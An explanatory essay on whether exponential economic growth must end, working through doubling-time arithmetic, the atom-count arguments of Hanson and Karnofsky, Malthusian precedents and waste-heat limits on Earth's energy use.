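# Long-run limits to economic growth: why exponential growth cannot last, and what that means for growth after AI

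## Growth rates, doubling times and what GDP counts

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually state it as a percentage per year. A steady percentage adds a larger amount of output each year, because every increase becomes part of the base for the next one. This is called exponential growth. The Earth, by contrast, has a nearly constant mass and receives a nearly constant flow of sunlight, and even a civilisation that spread into space could not travel faster than light. These constraints raise the long-running question of whether growth must one day stop, and at what size of economy. Any limit would arrive sooner if growth reached 10% a year or more, as some people in the AI industry now expect. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) disputes those forecasts for the next 10 to 15 years.

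### What GDP counts

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product, or GDP. *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), a teaching essay from the St. Louis Fed, defines GDP as the "total market value of all final goods and services" that an economy produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for $1, a miller grinds it and sells the flour for $2, and a baker sells the loaf for $5. GDP rises by $5, the price of the loaf, although the three sales total $8. *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025), from Our World in Data, defines GDP as total value added, which gives the same $5 because the farmer added $1, the miller $1 and the baker $3.

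Prices change from year to year, so a rise in GDP measured in money may reflect higher prices rather than more output. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If the money value of output rises by 8% in a year when prices rise by 4.7%, real GDP has grown by 1.08/1.047 − 1, or about 3.2%. From here on, "growth" without qualification means growth in world real GDP.

Comparing countries requires a second correction, because a dollar buys more in some places than in others. Statisticians use a hypothetical currency called the international dollar to make this correction. One 2021 international dollar buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. According to Our World in Data, it is meant to buy the same quantity and quality of goods and services in any place and at any time.

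GDP measures value rather than tonnes, joules or objects, which matters for any argument about physical limits. A haircut, a song and a piece of software all enter GDP at what buyers pay for them, and a better medicine can add to real GDP even if the pill weighs the same as the old one. Growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). The definition of GDP doesn't tie a dollar to any particular amount of matter, but it also doesn't guarantee that people will find ever more value in the same amount of matter.

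GDP is also an imperfect measure of what people gain. It leaves out unpaid work at home, and Moll and Imas point out that it may miss part of the benefit people get from AI.

GDP comparisons are even less reliable over centuries. Goods that did not exist in 1820 have no price from that year to compare with their price in 2020, so researchers link many comparisons over shorter periods. Our World in Data uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them back to 1820 using growth rates from one historical database, then further back using growth rates from an older one. It rounds the earlier results because the underlying data are uncertain. Any claim that the economy has grown a hundredfold therefore depends on a chain of estimates, and measuring a future billionfold increase would require a much longer chain that includes goods nobody has yet imagined.

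Growth in total GDP differs from growth in GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population and the better guide to living standards. In *The World Economy*, Maddison (2001) estimated that since the year 1000 the world's population had risen 22-fold and GDP per person 13-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 286-fold rise in world GDP, which he reported as nearly 300-fold. An economy can grow without anyone becoming richer if its population grows, and people can become richer in an economy of constant size if the population shrinks. Limits on matter and energy apply to total GDP, since everyone draws on the same supply.

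### From growth rates to doubling times

The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which real GDP rises in a year. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% that year, down from 3.5% in 2025 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

*Growth, Illusions and Realities*, a set of lecture notes on the work of the economist Thomas Piketty, points out that growth of 1% is imperceptible from one year to the next but raises output by a third over a generation of 30 years.

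To find how long growth takes to reach a given size, start with output today, Y₀. After one year at growth rate g, output is Y₀ × (1+g). After two years it is Y₀ × (1+g)², and after T years it is Y₀ × (1+g)ᵀ. Output has grown by a factor F when

(1+g)ᵀ = F.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides brings the exponent down, so that T × ln(1+g) = ln F, and therefore

**T = ln F / ln(1+g).**

Setting F = 2 gives the doubling time. At 2% a year it is 0.693/0.0198, or 35 years. At the IMF's 3.1% it is about 23 years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage, which works well only for small rates. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years, but the true doubling time is one year.

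| Growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 116 years | 349 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 24 years | 72 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 26 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |

Rearranging the same formula gives the annual growth rate as F^(1/T) − 1, where F is the growth factor and T is the number of years. HumanProgress, in *Global income is rising*, cites estimates that average world income per person rose from $2,021 in 1900 to $14,574 in 2016. That is a factor of 7.2 in 116 years, or 1.72% a year.

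Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which few people would guess from the rate alone. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times larger after 15 years and a hundred times larger after 30. Their advice is a good check on intuition, but the calculation doesn't show which of these futures is likely.

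### How recent today's growth is

Growth of a few percent a year is recent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) puts growth in the UK's real GDP per person at about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, at which income takes roughly a thousand years to double. Growth in single years could be far above or below that average. By 1850 the rate had settled at about 1.02%, which doubles income in 68 years, and it stayed there until 1913. World population also grew slowly, by 0.4% a year in the 18th century and 0.6% in the 19th, according to *Growth, Illusions and Realities*. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, Halperin estimates that the time world GDP takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years in the remote past to about 35 years in modern times. The early figure is little more than informed guesswork, and Halperin concedes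 that GDP a million years ago is hard to measure. The modern figure is rounded and corresponds to growth of 2% a year, the rate at which output per person in the United States has grown for 150 years. World GDP is now growing somewhat faster than that because population is still rising and some poorer countries are catching up with richer ones. Maddison's 300-fold increase would have needed growth of only about 0.6% a year if spread evenly over the thousand years, but most of it came late.

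### Ceilings, speed limits and headroom

Two kinds of limit could restrain an economy, and discussions of growth often confuse them. A ceiling limits how large something can become, such as output, energy use or the number of computers. A speed limit restricts how fast the economy can grow, whatever its size. A reservoir has both. Its volume is a ceiling on how much water it can hold, and the river's flow, which can't be inferred from that volume, limits how fast it can fill.

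Evidence about how large an economy can become helps us estimate how long growth can last, but we need separate evidence about how fast it can grow in the meantime. Suppose output could in principle become a million times larger than today's. Growth of 30% a year might still be impossible, because factories and power stations take time to build. Even if that rate were possible, it could not continue for long.

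Headroom is the factor by which a quantity can still grow before it reaches a given ceiling. If the world uses one unit of some resource a year and could never use more than a thousand, the headroom is 1,000. Writing H for the headroom of output, the longest time for which growth at rate g can continue is

T = ln H / ln(1+g).

This is a maximum. Growth would probably slow before it reached the ceiling, and then the steady rate would end sooner.

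Arguments about long-run limits depend mostly on the logarithm in this formula, which turns multiplication into addition. Making the ceiling a thousand times higher adds a fixed number of years to the wait, 349 at 2% growth and 72 at 10%, however much headroom there was to begin with.

Rough estimates of how large the economy could ever become can still yield informative dates, because raising the ceiling by a large factor increases the time needed to reach it by a much smaller one. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach a million times its present size in 698 years and a billion times in 1,047. At 10% a year, it would take 145 and 217 years. At either rate, a ceiling a thousand times higher takes about 50% longer to reach. Showing that an estimated ceiling is ten or a hundred times too low therefore often changes the conclusion very little.

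If the economy can grow a millionfold before reaching its limit, cutting growth from 2% to 1% a year means that growth ends after 1,388 years instead of 698. That delay is nearly twice what raising the limit a thousandfold would add at 2% growth. An estimated date for the end of growth is therefore only as reliable as the growth rate it assumes, and nobody knows what the rate will be over several centuries.

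### Two sources of growth

A ceiling on a physical resource is not yet a ceiling on GDP, because GDP counts value. To connect the two, write output as a product:

**Y = v × R.**

Here Y is real GDP, R is the quantity of resources the economy uses in a year, and v is the value it obtains from each unit of resource. R can be energy in joules, with v in dollars per joule, or material in tonnes, with v in dollars per tonne. A carmaker doubles its R if it buys twice as much steel and sells twice as many identical cars, and raises its v if it designs a better car that uses the same amount of steel.

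The equation is true by definition, since v is simply Y divided by R. It has no content about what causes growth, and its use is in keeping the accounts. If v grows by a fraction g_v in a year and R by a fraction g_R, then output grows by

g_Y = g_v + g_R + (g_v × g_R).

The last term is tiny at ordinary rates, so the growth rate of output Y is roughly the growth rate of v plus that of R. If v grows by 1% and R by 2%, Y grows by 3.02%. The approximation is less accurate at very high rates. If v grows by 10% and R by 20%, Y grows by 32%.

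Headroom splits in the same way, except that the factors multiply. If resource use could grow a thousandfold and value per unit of resources tenfold, output could grow ten-thousandfold. At 2% a year that would take 465 years, with 349 due to the rise in resource use and 116 to the rise in value per unit. At 10% a year it would take about 97 years.

Now suppose that R has a ceiling and v has none. Once resource use levels off, all growth has to come from v. Output can still grow without end if people keep finding more value in each joule or tonne, by the same percentage every year. If v also has a ceiling, then Y cannot exceed the product of the two ceilings, and we can use the formula to calculate the latest date by which exponential growth must end. The dispute over whether growth can go on for ever is therefore about whether R or v can grow for ever. The best-known argument for an end to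 growth begins by counting the atoms within humanity's reach. That count limits R, but limiting Y also requires a premise about how much value people could obtain from each atom.

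## The argument from finite matter

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The amount of matter that people can reach by any given date is finite.
2. The value that people can obtain each year from a given amount of matter has an upper bound, which no technology can raise.
3. Output that grows at a constant positive rate passes any fixed bound, and it passes even enormous bounds within a period that is short by astronomical standards.

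Therefore growth at a constant rate must end.

People can reach more matter as they travel farther. But nothing travels faster than light, so the amount within reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and growth at a constant percentage rate eventually outpaces that.

Let N be the number of atoms within reach, and let x be the largest output that one atom could support, measured in present-day world economies. Output can then never exceed xN times its present level, so xN is the headroom. Growth at rate g can last at most

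**T = (ln N + ln x) / ln(1+g)** years.

Astronomical measurements of mass give a rough value for N, but nobody has a comparable estimate of x. The economist Robin Hanson (*Limits To Growth*, 2009) and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (*This Can't Go On*, 2021), therefore worked backwards. They assumed a growth rate and a period, then found how large x would have to be.

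### The two calculations

Hanson assumed that the world economy doubles every 15 years, or grows 4.7% a year, for 10,000 years. That is about 667 doublings, which would multiply output by 2⁶⁶⁷, or about 10²⁰⁰.

The next step is to divide this output among the available atoms. Hanson rounded today's population to ten billion people, or 10¹⁰, so the future economy would equal that of 10²¹⁰ people at today's average income. He put the number of atoms at about 10⁵⁷ in the solar system and 10⁷⁰ in the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light-years. Dividing 10²¹⁰ by 10⁷⁰ gives 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom. Fewer, richer people would give the same total, such as one person per atom with 10¹⁴⁰ times today's average income.

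A growth rate of 4.7% is above the present world rate, so Hanson also tried a much slower one, with the economy doubling once a century, or growing by about 0.7% a year. After a million years it would have doubled 10,000 times and grown by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰, and each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10²⁹⁵⁰ people.

Karnofsky assumed that the world economy grows 2% a year, his estimate of growth in the richest economies, for 8,200 years. The logarithm of 1.02 to base 10 is 0.0086, and 8,200 × 0.0086 is 70.5, so the economy grows by a factor of about 3×10⁷⁰. To estimate the number of atoms in the Milky Way, he used the highest mass he found listed for it, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the Sun. Multiplying by the Sun's mass of 2×10³⁰ kilograms and dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67×10⁻²⁷ kilograms, gives 5.4×10⁶⁹ atoms, which he rounded up to 10⁷⁰. Each atom would then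 have to support about three economies the size of today's world economy, or about six without the rounding.

The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, but the atom count is too high. One reason is that it treats the whole galaxy as hydrogen, the lightest atom. A larger error is counting dark matter, which makes up most of the galaxy's mass and does not consist of atoms. Sandberg and Manheim's *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) puts the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion Suns, of which only about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That is roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. No one could reach most of them in 8,200 years, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

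### How little the inputs matter

Correcting the atom count changes the date very little. The table below shows how long growth could last before output reached one present-day world economy per atom (x = 1). The last row uses the physicist Albert Bartlett's count from *The New Flat Earth Society* (1996), which assumes one atom in every cubic centimetre of the known universe. That is far too many, because most of space is nearly empty. The row also does not account for the speed of light.

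| Matter available | Atoms | At 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 10⁵⁷ | 13,200 years | 6,630 years | 1,380 years |
| Milky Way, ordinary matter only | 10⁶⁸ | 15,700 years | 7,910 years | 1,640 years |
| Milky Way, Karnofsky's rounded count | 10⁷⁰ | 16,200 years | 8,140 years | 1,690 years |
| Known universe, Bartlett's count | 3×10⁸⁵ | 19,800 years | 9,940 years | 2,070 years |

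Going from the solar system to the known universe multiplies the number of atoms by 3×10²⁸ but extends the time growth can last by only half. The growth rate matters far more. At 0.1% a year, the economy would take 161,000 years to reach the size of one present-day world economy per atom, assuming 10⁷⁰ atoms.

The starting size matters about as little as the atom count. If today's output were a thousand times larger than the statistics show, and the greatest possible output stayed the same, growth at 2% would end 349 years sooner. If the threshold were one average person's income per atom instead of one world economy per atom, it would be ten billion times lower, and the economy would reach it about 1,160 years sooner.

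Sandberg and Manheim instead fixed the period at 100,000 years and asked what rate of return the galaxy could provide. In one of their cases, humanity immediately settles the whole Milky Way and converts all its mass into people, each of whom produces as much every year as the entire world does now. The total output over 100,000 years is still a return of only about 0.1% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would be 0.3%. Growth at 2% a year over the same period would multiply the economy by 10⁸⁶⁰.

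### What the argument establishes

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim about exponential growth is mathematics, and the claim about reachable matter rests on well-tested physics. The bound on value depends partly on physics and partly on what people, or whatever beings come after them, can value. This premise has the least direct evidence, and the argument depends on it most.

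GDP measures value rather than matter, so no law of physics prevents an atom from supporting a whole world economy. Karnofsky chose "one world economy per atom" as a benchmark because most readers find it absurd, and a sceptic can reasonably reply that absurdity is a poor guide to conditions 8,000 years from now. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar objection to Hanson on Econlib (2009), arguing that growth could continue for ever in virtual reality.

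At 2% growth, every tenfold increase in x, the maximum value per atom, adds 116 years. If an atom could support a trillion present-day world economies, growth could last about 1,400 years longer than in the table. For growth to last 100,000 years with 10⁷⁰ atoms, each atom would have to support 10⁷⁹⁰ present-day world economies. Anyone who expects 2% growth to last that long must believe either that value per atom has no limit or that the limit, measured in present-day world economies, is a number with hundreds of digits.

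Karnofsky tested the benchmark in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He imagined a galaxy in which every atom was a person living through a "perfect year", each second of which was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He calculated that growth at 2% would produce that much value in 9,150 years. His figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, and correcting it gives about 9,010 years. These extravagant assumptions therefore add only about 870 years to the table's figure of 8,140.

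This makes a bound within the next 10,000 years plausible but does not prove that one exists. Karnofsky wrote that the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that 2% growth for that long remained possible in theory. He argues that nobody has offered a positive reason to expect it. The trend is only a couple of centuries old, and extending it to 10,000 years means assuming it will last about fifty times longer than it has so far.

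The argument gives only the latest date by which exponential growth must end. Growth could slow next century for reasons unrelated to the number of atoms in the galaxy, such as shrinking populations, harder research or a catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks that stagnation, an explosion of growth or a collapse could each end the present trend well before the limit. At the limit, growth at a constant percentage rate becomes impossible, but output could still rise by ever smaller percentages as people reached more matter.

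### Whether such distant limits matter

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the objections to the idea that AI could make economic growth about ten times faster. They agreed that physical limits must eventually block growth, but thought they were too far away to do so this century.

The number of atoms does not rule out growth of 30% a year for the rest of this century. At that rate, the economy in 2100 would be about 270 million times its present size, which is a tiny fraction of the 10⁷⁰-fold growth that the atom limit allows. An economist who doubts that 30% growth is possible needs other reasons, such as a limit on how fast the economy can grow or a much lower limit on some essential resource.

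The argument matters more to anyone who assumes a constant growth rate over very long periods. Economists often count a future benefit for less than the same benefit today, partly because money invested now would grow in the meantime. At 2% a year, a benefit 10,000 years away is worth only 10⁻⁸⁶ of the same benefit now. To justify that figure, an investment would have to grow 10⁸⁶-fold, which the benchmark of one world economy per atom would rule out. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that discount rates for the very distant future should be much lower. Their conclusion applies only to discounting based on investment returns. A limit on growth doesn't affect discounting for the risk that the benefit never arrives.

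Karnofsky uses this limit to argue that present growth is unusual. Even the latest date for the end of 2% growth is closer to us than the start of farming, which was more than 8,200 years ago. If there can be at most 82 more centuries of growth at today's rate, the current century is likely to be among the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history. The exception he notes is that long periods of decline could make room for more centuries of fast growth.

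### Whether unknown physics could remove the limits

A different objection is that the arithmetic is right but the physics may be wrong. Physicists fundamentally revised their understanding of space, time and matter in the early 20th century, and they may do so again over the next 8,000 years. Perhaps people will learn to travel faster than light or to create matter.

Hanson acknowledges this condition. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, which Business Insider reprinted in *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he writes that growth must end "unless we greatly misunderstand the nature of physical law". He adds that even links to new universes would probably make little difference to the resources left in our own. That may be so, but if people could pass through such a link and use whatever they found on the other side, the first premise might fail.

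Sandberg and Manheim concede that nobody can refute the objection, but give two reasons for doubting it. New theories have usually extended successful older ones without discarding them, as Einstein's account of gravity did with Newton's. Major revisions have also tended to add restrictions, as when relativity made the speed of light a maximum that Newton's mechanics had lacked. This record is too short to settle what physicists will discover in the next several thousand years, but it gives no particular reason to expect those discoveries to remove limits.

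New physics would also have to provide an extraordinary amount of matter. A discovery that made a billion times more matter available would extend 2% growth by 1,047 years. If the value of each atom remained bounded, sustaining that growth forever would require the supply of usable matter to keep doubling every 35 years. Most imaginable discoveries, including a way of travelling at a thousand times the speed of light, would only postpone the end of exponential growth.

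A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, an online discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper, put the chance that physicists are wrong about finitude at more than 0.1%. The commenter was concerned with infinite expected value. If people weigh each outcome by its probability, even a small chance of infinite value outweighs every finite possibility. That is a serious problem for decision theory, but it hardly changes the forecast for growth, because a 0.1% chance that the limits are illusory leaves a 99.9% chance that they are real.

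### From Malthus to the atom count

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, would outgrow the food supply. According to *Thoughts on long-term energy supplies* in Physics Today, he understood that populations could grow steadily and that food production could not. His argument has the same form as the modern one, in which a quantity that grows by a constant percentage must eventually overtake one that does not.

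The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), considers Malthus's logic sound but his premises false. Malthus extrapolated a rate of population growth from an unusual period. Devereaux expects living standards to keep rising even as the world's population approaches a peak of about 10.5 billion. The argument from finite matter could likewise be valid but reach a false conclusion if value per atom turned out to have no bound.

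The best-known 20th-century version of this argument is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, an international association. The team used a computer model to track population, food, industrial output, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources. In one example, a resource has reserves that would last 400 years at a constant rate of use. If use grows exponentially, the resource remains affordable for only 125 years, and doubling the reserves extends that to only 145. For the same mathematical reason, the number of atoms matters very little. The team concluded that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly within 100 years if use continued to grow as they projected.

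Julian Simon, an economist who spent much of his career opposing such forecasts, replied that known reserves tend to increase as people use them. Econlib's account of his work gives the example of iron, which had estimated world reserves of 19 billion tonnes in 1950. Over the next 30 years, people smelted 11 billion tonnes, which should have left 8 billion, but known reserves had grown. Reserves include only deposits that prospectors have found and that are worth mining, so exploration and better methods can increase them even though the amount of iron in the Earth stays the same.

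Simon went much further when he wrote in 1995 that existing technology could supply an ever-growing population for the next seven billion years. One of Bartlett's correspondents reported that Simon had corrected this to seven million. Bartlett calculated that a population growing by 1% a year would reach about 10³⁰⁴¹⁰ people in seven million years, and that it would equal his count of atoms in the known universe after only 17,000 years. Since a human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, the population would run out of matter thousands of years before that. Applied to population, the argument needs no contentious premise about value, because everyone agrees that a person requires some minimum amount of matter. It is much less obvious that a dollar of GDP does.

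A claim that growth will stop because one resource runs out is harder to defend than a claim about all matter. A forecast based on iron, for example, depends on how much iron people can eventually extract, how efficiently they will use it and whether they can replace it with aluminium, plastic or something not yet invented. It fails if any of these estimates is badly wrong. The argument from finite matter counts every atom, including those in any substitute, so replacing one material with another cannot enlarge the total. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long-standing dispute between people who stress finite resources and people who expect substitution and higher productivity to relax those limits. When the resource is all matter, substitution cannot relax the limit, so growth can continue only if people get more value from each atom.

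The essay *Can Exponential Economic Growth Continue Forever?* makes the same distinction without counting atoms. It measures "negentropy", which is roughly how far the matter within reach is from complete disorder. People use some of it up whenever they turn useful energy into waste heat, and recycling cannot restore the total. If people used 2% more negentropy each year, the solar system's supply would run out after 4,000 years and the galaxy's after 7,000. The essay assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that total entropy never falls. It accepts that the economy could keep growing if people found a way to produce more value without using more energy.

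Counting all resources rather than particular ones makes the argument robust, but the limit it implies is far in the future. Sandberg and Manheim call this limit "less immediate, and more fundamental" than the ecological limits that economists usually discuss. Failed forecasts about particular minerals are therefore little evidence against it. The eventual exhaustion of the galaxy also gives little reason to expect copper or oil to run short this century. Energy is an intermediate case because people can switch from coal to sunlight or uranium, but they cannot produce anything without using some energy.

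## Energy use and waste heat on Earth

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion joules a second. That is enough to run a 2,400-watt electric kettle day and night for every person alive. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of use, but only about 155 years if use grew by 2% a year. The oceans also hold deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors if engineers get them to work on a large scale. It would last 25 billion years at today's rate, or about 1,000 years at 2% growth.

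The heat from using that much energy would make the planet unliveable long before the deuterium ran out. Switching fuels does not avoid the heat, because coal, uranium and deuterium all release it. Heat is therefore the firmest limit on energy use for an economy that stays on Earth and solves its fuel problem. An economy that never got beyond fossil fuels and today's kind of nuclear power would run short of fuel first.

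### How a planet sheds heat

Almost all the energy people use soon turns into heat. A car's motion becomes heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Better efficiency lets people do more with each joule, but the joule still becomes heat. The exceptions, such as radio signals that escape into space, are small.

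Space is almost a perfect vacuum, so no air or water can carry heat away from the Earth. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates

**σT⁴** watts per square metre,

where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸ and T is in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so 15 °C is 288 K. Because of the fourth power, a surface that becomes 1% hotter in kelvins radiates about 4% more.

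Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. The planet intercepts it over a disc of its own radius, a total of 173,000 TW. It reflects about 30% and absorbs the other 121,000 TW, or 238 watts per square metre of its surface. To stay at a steady temperature, it has to radiate the same amount. A black surface would radiate that much at 255 K, or −18 °C. The real surface averages about 288 K because greenhouse gases absorb some of the outgoing radiation and send part of it back down.

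Now suppose that people release an extra Q terawatts from fuel, while the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect stay the same. The Earth warms until its radiation has risen by the factor 1 + Q/121,000. Since radiation goes with the fourth power of temperature, the new temperature is

**T = 288 × (1 + Q/121,000)^(1/4)** kelvins.

Today's energy use of 20 TW is 0.017% of the absorbed sunlight, and the formula gives a warming of 0.012 K, which is too small to notice. If energy use grows by 2% a year, the warming is 0.09 K after one century and 0.6 K after two, but it reaches 4.4 K after three and 28 K after four.

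### An extrapolation to boiling point

The physicist Murphy published the best-known version of this calculation in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He assumed that energy use would grow by 2.3% a year, which is close to the average for the past century and multiplies use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water (373 K) in just over 400 years. People would by then be releasing about 264,000 TW of heat, about 1.5 times the power of all the sunlight that strikes the planet.

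Murphy wrote that this was "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". Past growth in energy use depended on a rising population and on fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. Growth has slowed over the last 50 years. He doesn't think it plausible that the economy will ever become large enough for waste heat to be a real concern. His calculation rules out several more centuries of growth in energy use on Earth at the historical rate, but it doesn't show when or why that growth will end.

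Waste heat is also not an important cause of current warming. Murphy puts the present imbalance between absorbed and radiated energy at about 1 watt per square metre, which he says is ten times the contribution of waste heat. The correct ratio is about 25, because he divided the heat by the area of the Earth's disc, whereas the imbalance is an average over the whole surface, which is four times larger. Spread over the whole surface, 20 TW of waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre.

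### How much heat people could stand

The planet would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. In *Population Growth, Energy Use*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) looked for the point at which people could no longer tolerate the heat. They updated a 1975 calculation by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who had set the limit at 1 K of warming. Reaching that limit would take 2,100 TW, about a hundred times what the world uses now. Von Hoerner expected this to happen around 2050 because he assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, as it then did in Western economies. His physics was sound, but energy use has grown far more slowly than he assumed.

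Mullan and Haqq-Misra used research on heat stress to set their own limit. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. The combined effect of heat and humidity is usually measured by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. If it stays above 35 °C for long, the body overheats. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that parts of the tropics would begin to exceed this threshold after 7 K of global warming. Mullan and Haqq-Misra took 12 K as the limit for the planet as a whole.

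They calculated that, if reflectivity and the greenhouse effect stayed constant, waste heat would warm the Earth by 7 K at about 12,000 TW and by 12 K at about 22,000 TW. They then fitted exponential curves to world energy use and found growth rates of about 2.6% a year for 1850–2015 and 2.0% for 1975–2015. Warming would reach 12 K around 2370 at 2% growth, around 2290 at 2.6%, and around 2120 at von Hoerner's 7%.

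The historical record doesn't establish that any of these projections will come true. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also drew an S-shaped curve that levels off at 63 TW, about three times today's use, and it also fitted the past data adequately. On that path, waste heat never becomes important. They chose the curve as an illustration and gave no physical reason for its maximum, but its fit shows that 165 years of data are a weak basis for predicting the next 350.

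Malani and the geophysicist Dorian Abbot checked Murphy's result against global climate models, which include clouds and moisture. They used a different threshold, the runaway greenhouse. As the Earth warms, more water evaporates, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so it causes further warming. Beyond a certain point, this process continues until the oceans are gone. Estimates of how much extra sunlight would trigger it range from 10% to more than 21%, probably because models treat clouds differently. If waste heat affects the climate as sunlight does, the threshold is between about 12,000 and 25,000 TW. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach either figure in roughly 300 years.

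Mullan and Haqq-Misra's calculation gives only 7 K of warming at the lower of these figures, but it leaves out the extra water vapour and the loss of reflective ice, both of which would add to the warming. The tolerable amount of heat is therefore probably less than 12,000 TW. If it were only a third of that, 2% growth would reach the limit 55 years sooner.

| Threshold | Heat released | Headroom over today's use | Wait at 1% growth in energy use | Wait at 2% growth in energy use |
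|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 K of warming | 12,000 TW | 600 | 640 years | 320 years |
| 12 K of warming | 22,000 TW | 1,100 | 700 years | 350 years |
| Surface at boiling point | 264,000 TW | 13,000 | 950 years | 480 years |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, applies the same reasoning to any Earth-like planet with a technological species. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), they estimate that 1% annual growth in energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years.

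### From a ceiling on heat to a ceiling on GDP

All these waits are based on the growth rate of energy use, not of the economy. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, compared world GDP with world energy production from 1960 to 2015. They found that GDP rose roughly as energy production to the power 1.48, so a doubling of energy production went with a 2.8-fold rise in GDP. If this relationship persists, GDP growth of 2% a year requires energy growth of about 1.35% a year.

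They set the limit at 7 K of total warming, beyond which they expect damage to stop the economy from growing. In their scenarios, greenhouse gases cause 2 K of warming under strong climate policy, leaving 5 K for waste heat, or 5 K under weak policy, leaving 2 K. They treat solar, wind and hydroelectric power as adding no heat, but cap them according to the land available. The scenarios also differ in whether engineers develop a practically unlimited new source, either fusion or satellites that collect sunlight and beam the energy down.

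| Scenario | Warming from greenhouse gases | Cap on renewable energy | New energy source | GDP ceiling (2017 = 1) | Year at 2% GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 K | 23 TW | No | 1.3 | 2030 |
| 2 | 2 K | 114 TW | No | 14 | 2151 |
| 3 | 5 K | 23 TW | Yes | 1,784 | 2395 |
| 4 | 2 K | 114 TW | Yes | 7,003 | 2464 |

In scenarios 1 and 2, the economy runs short of energy while waste heat is still negligible, so the ceiling depends on how much land people use for solar panels and wind turbines. Hein and Rudelle expect continued fossil fuel use to push GDP above the ceiling in scenario 1. If it does, giving up those fuels might shrink the economy. In scenarios 3 and 4, waste heat sets the ceiling. Even in scenario 4, growth of 3% a year would end by 2317, and growth of 1% a year by 2907.

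These results depend heavily on the exponent of 1.48. In scenario 4, energy use rises to a little over 400 times its 2017 level while GDP rises 7,003-fold, so each joule would have to support about 17 times as much output as it does today. If energy intensity stopped falling now, GDP could grow only about 400-fold, and 2% growth would reach the ceiling after roughly 300 years instead of 447. If energy intensity fell faster than Hein and Rudelle assume, growth could last longer. Their curve fits the data very closely, but almost any two quantities that rise steadily for 55 years will fit such a curve, so the fit is weak evidence about the next four centuries.

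Malani and Abbot reached a wider range of answers by separating the causes of growth in energy use. Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while output per unit of energy improved by 1.2%. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives the growth of energy use, 2.07%. Forecasters expect population growth to stop within decades. If it did and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. A level of energy use that would take 300 to 400 years to reach at 2.3% growth would then take 1,300 to 1,700 years. Malani and Abbot give 1,500 to 2,000 because they round the ratio of the two growth rates up to five.

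They also built a model in which workers produce new ideas, and ideas raise the productivity of everything the economy uses. The key parameter, β, measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves. With β at 2.5, the median of estimates for several industries, the world reaches the heat limit in less than 100 years. With β at 1.1 it takes just under 200 years, with β at 1 it takes more than 1,000, and with β at 0.9 the world never reaches the limit.

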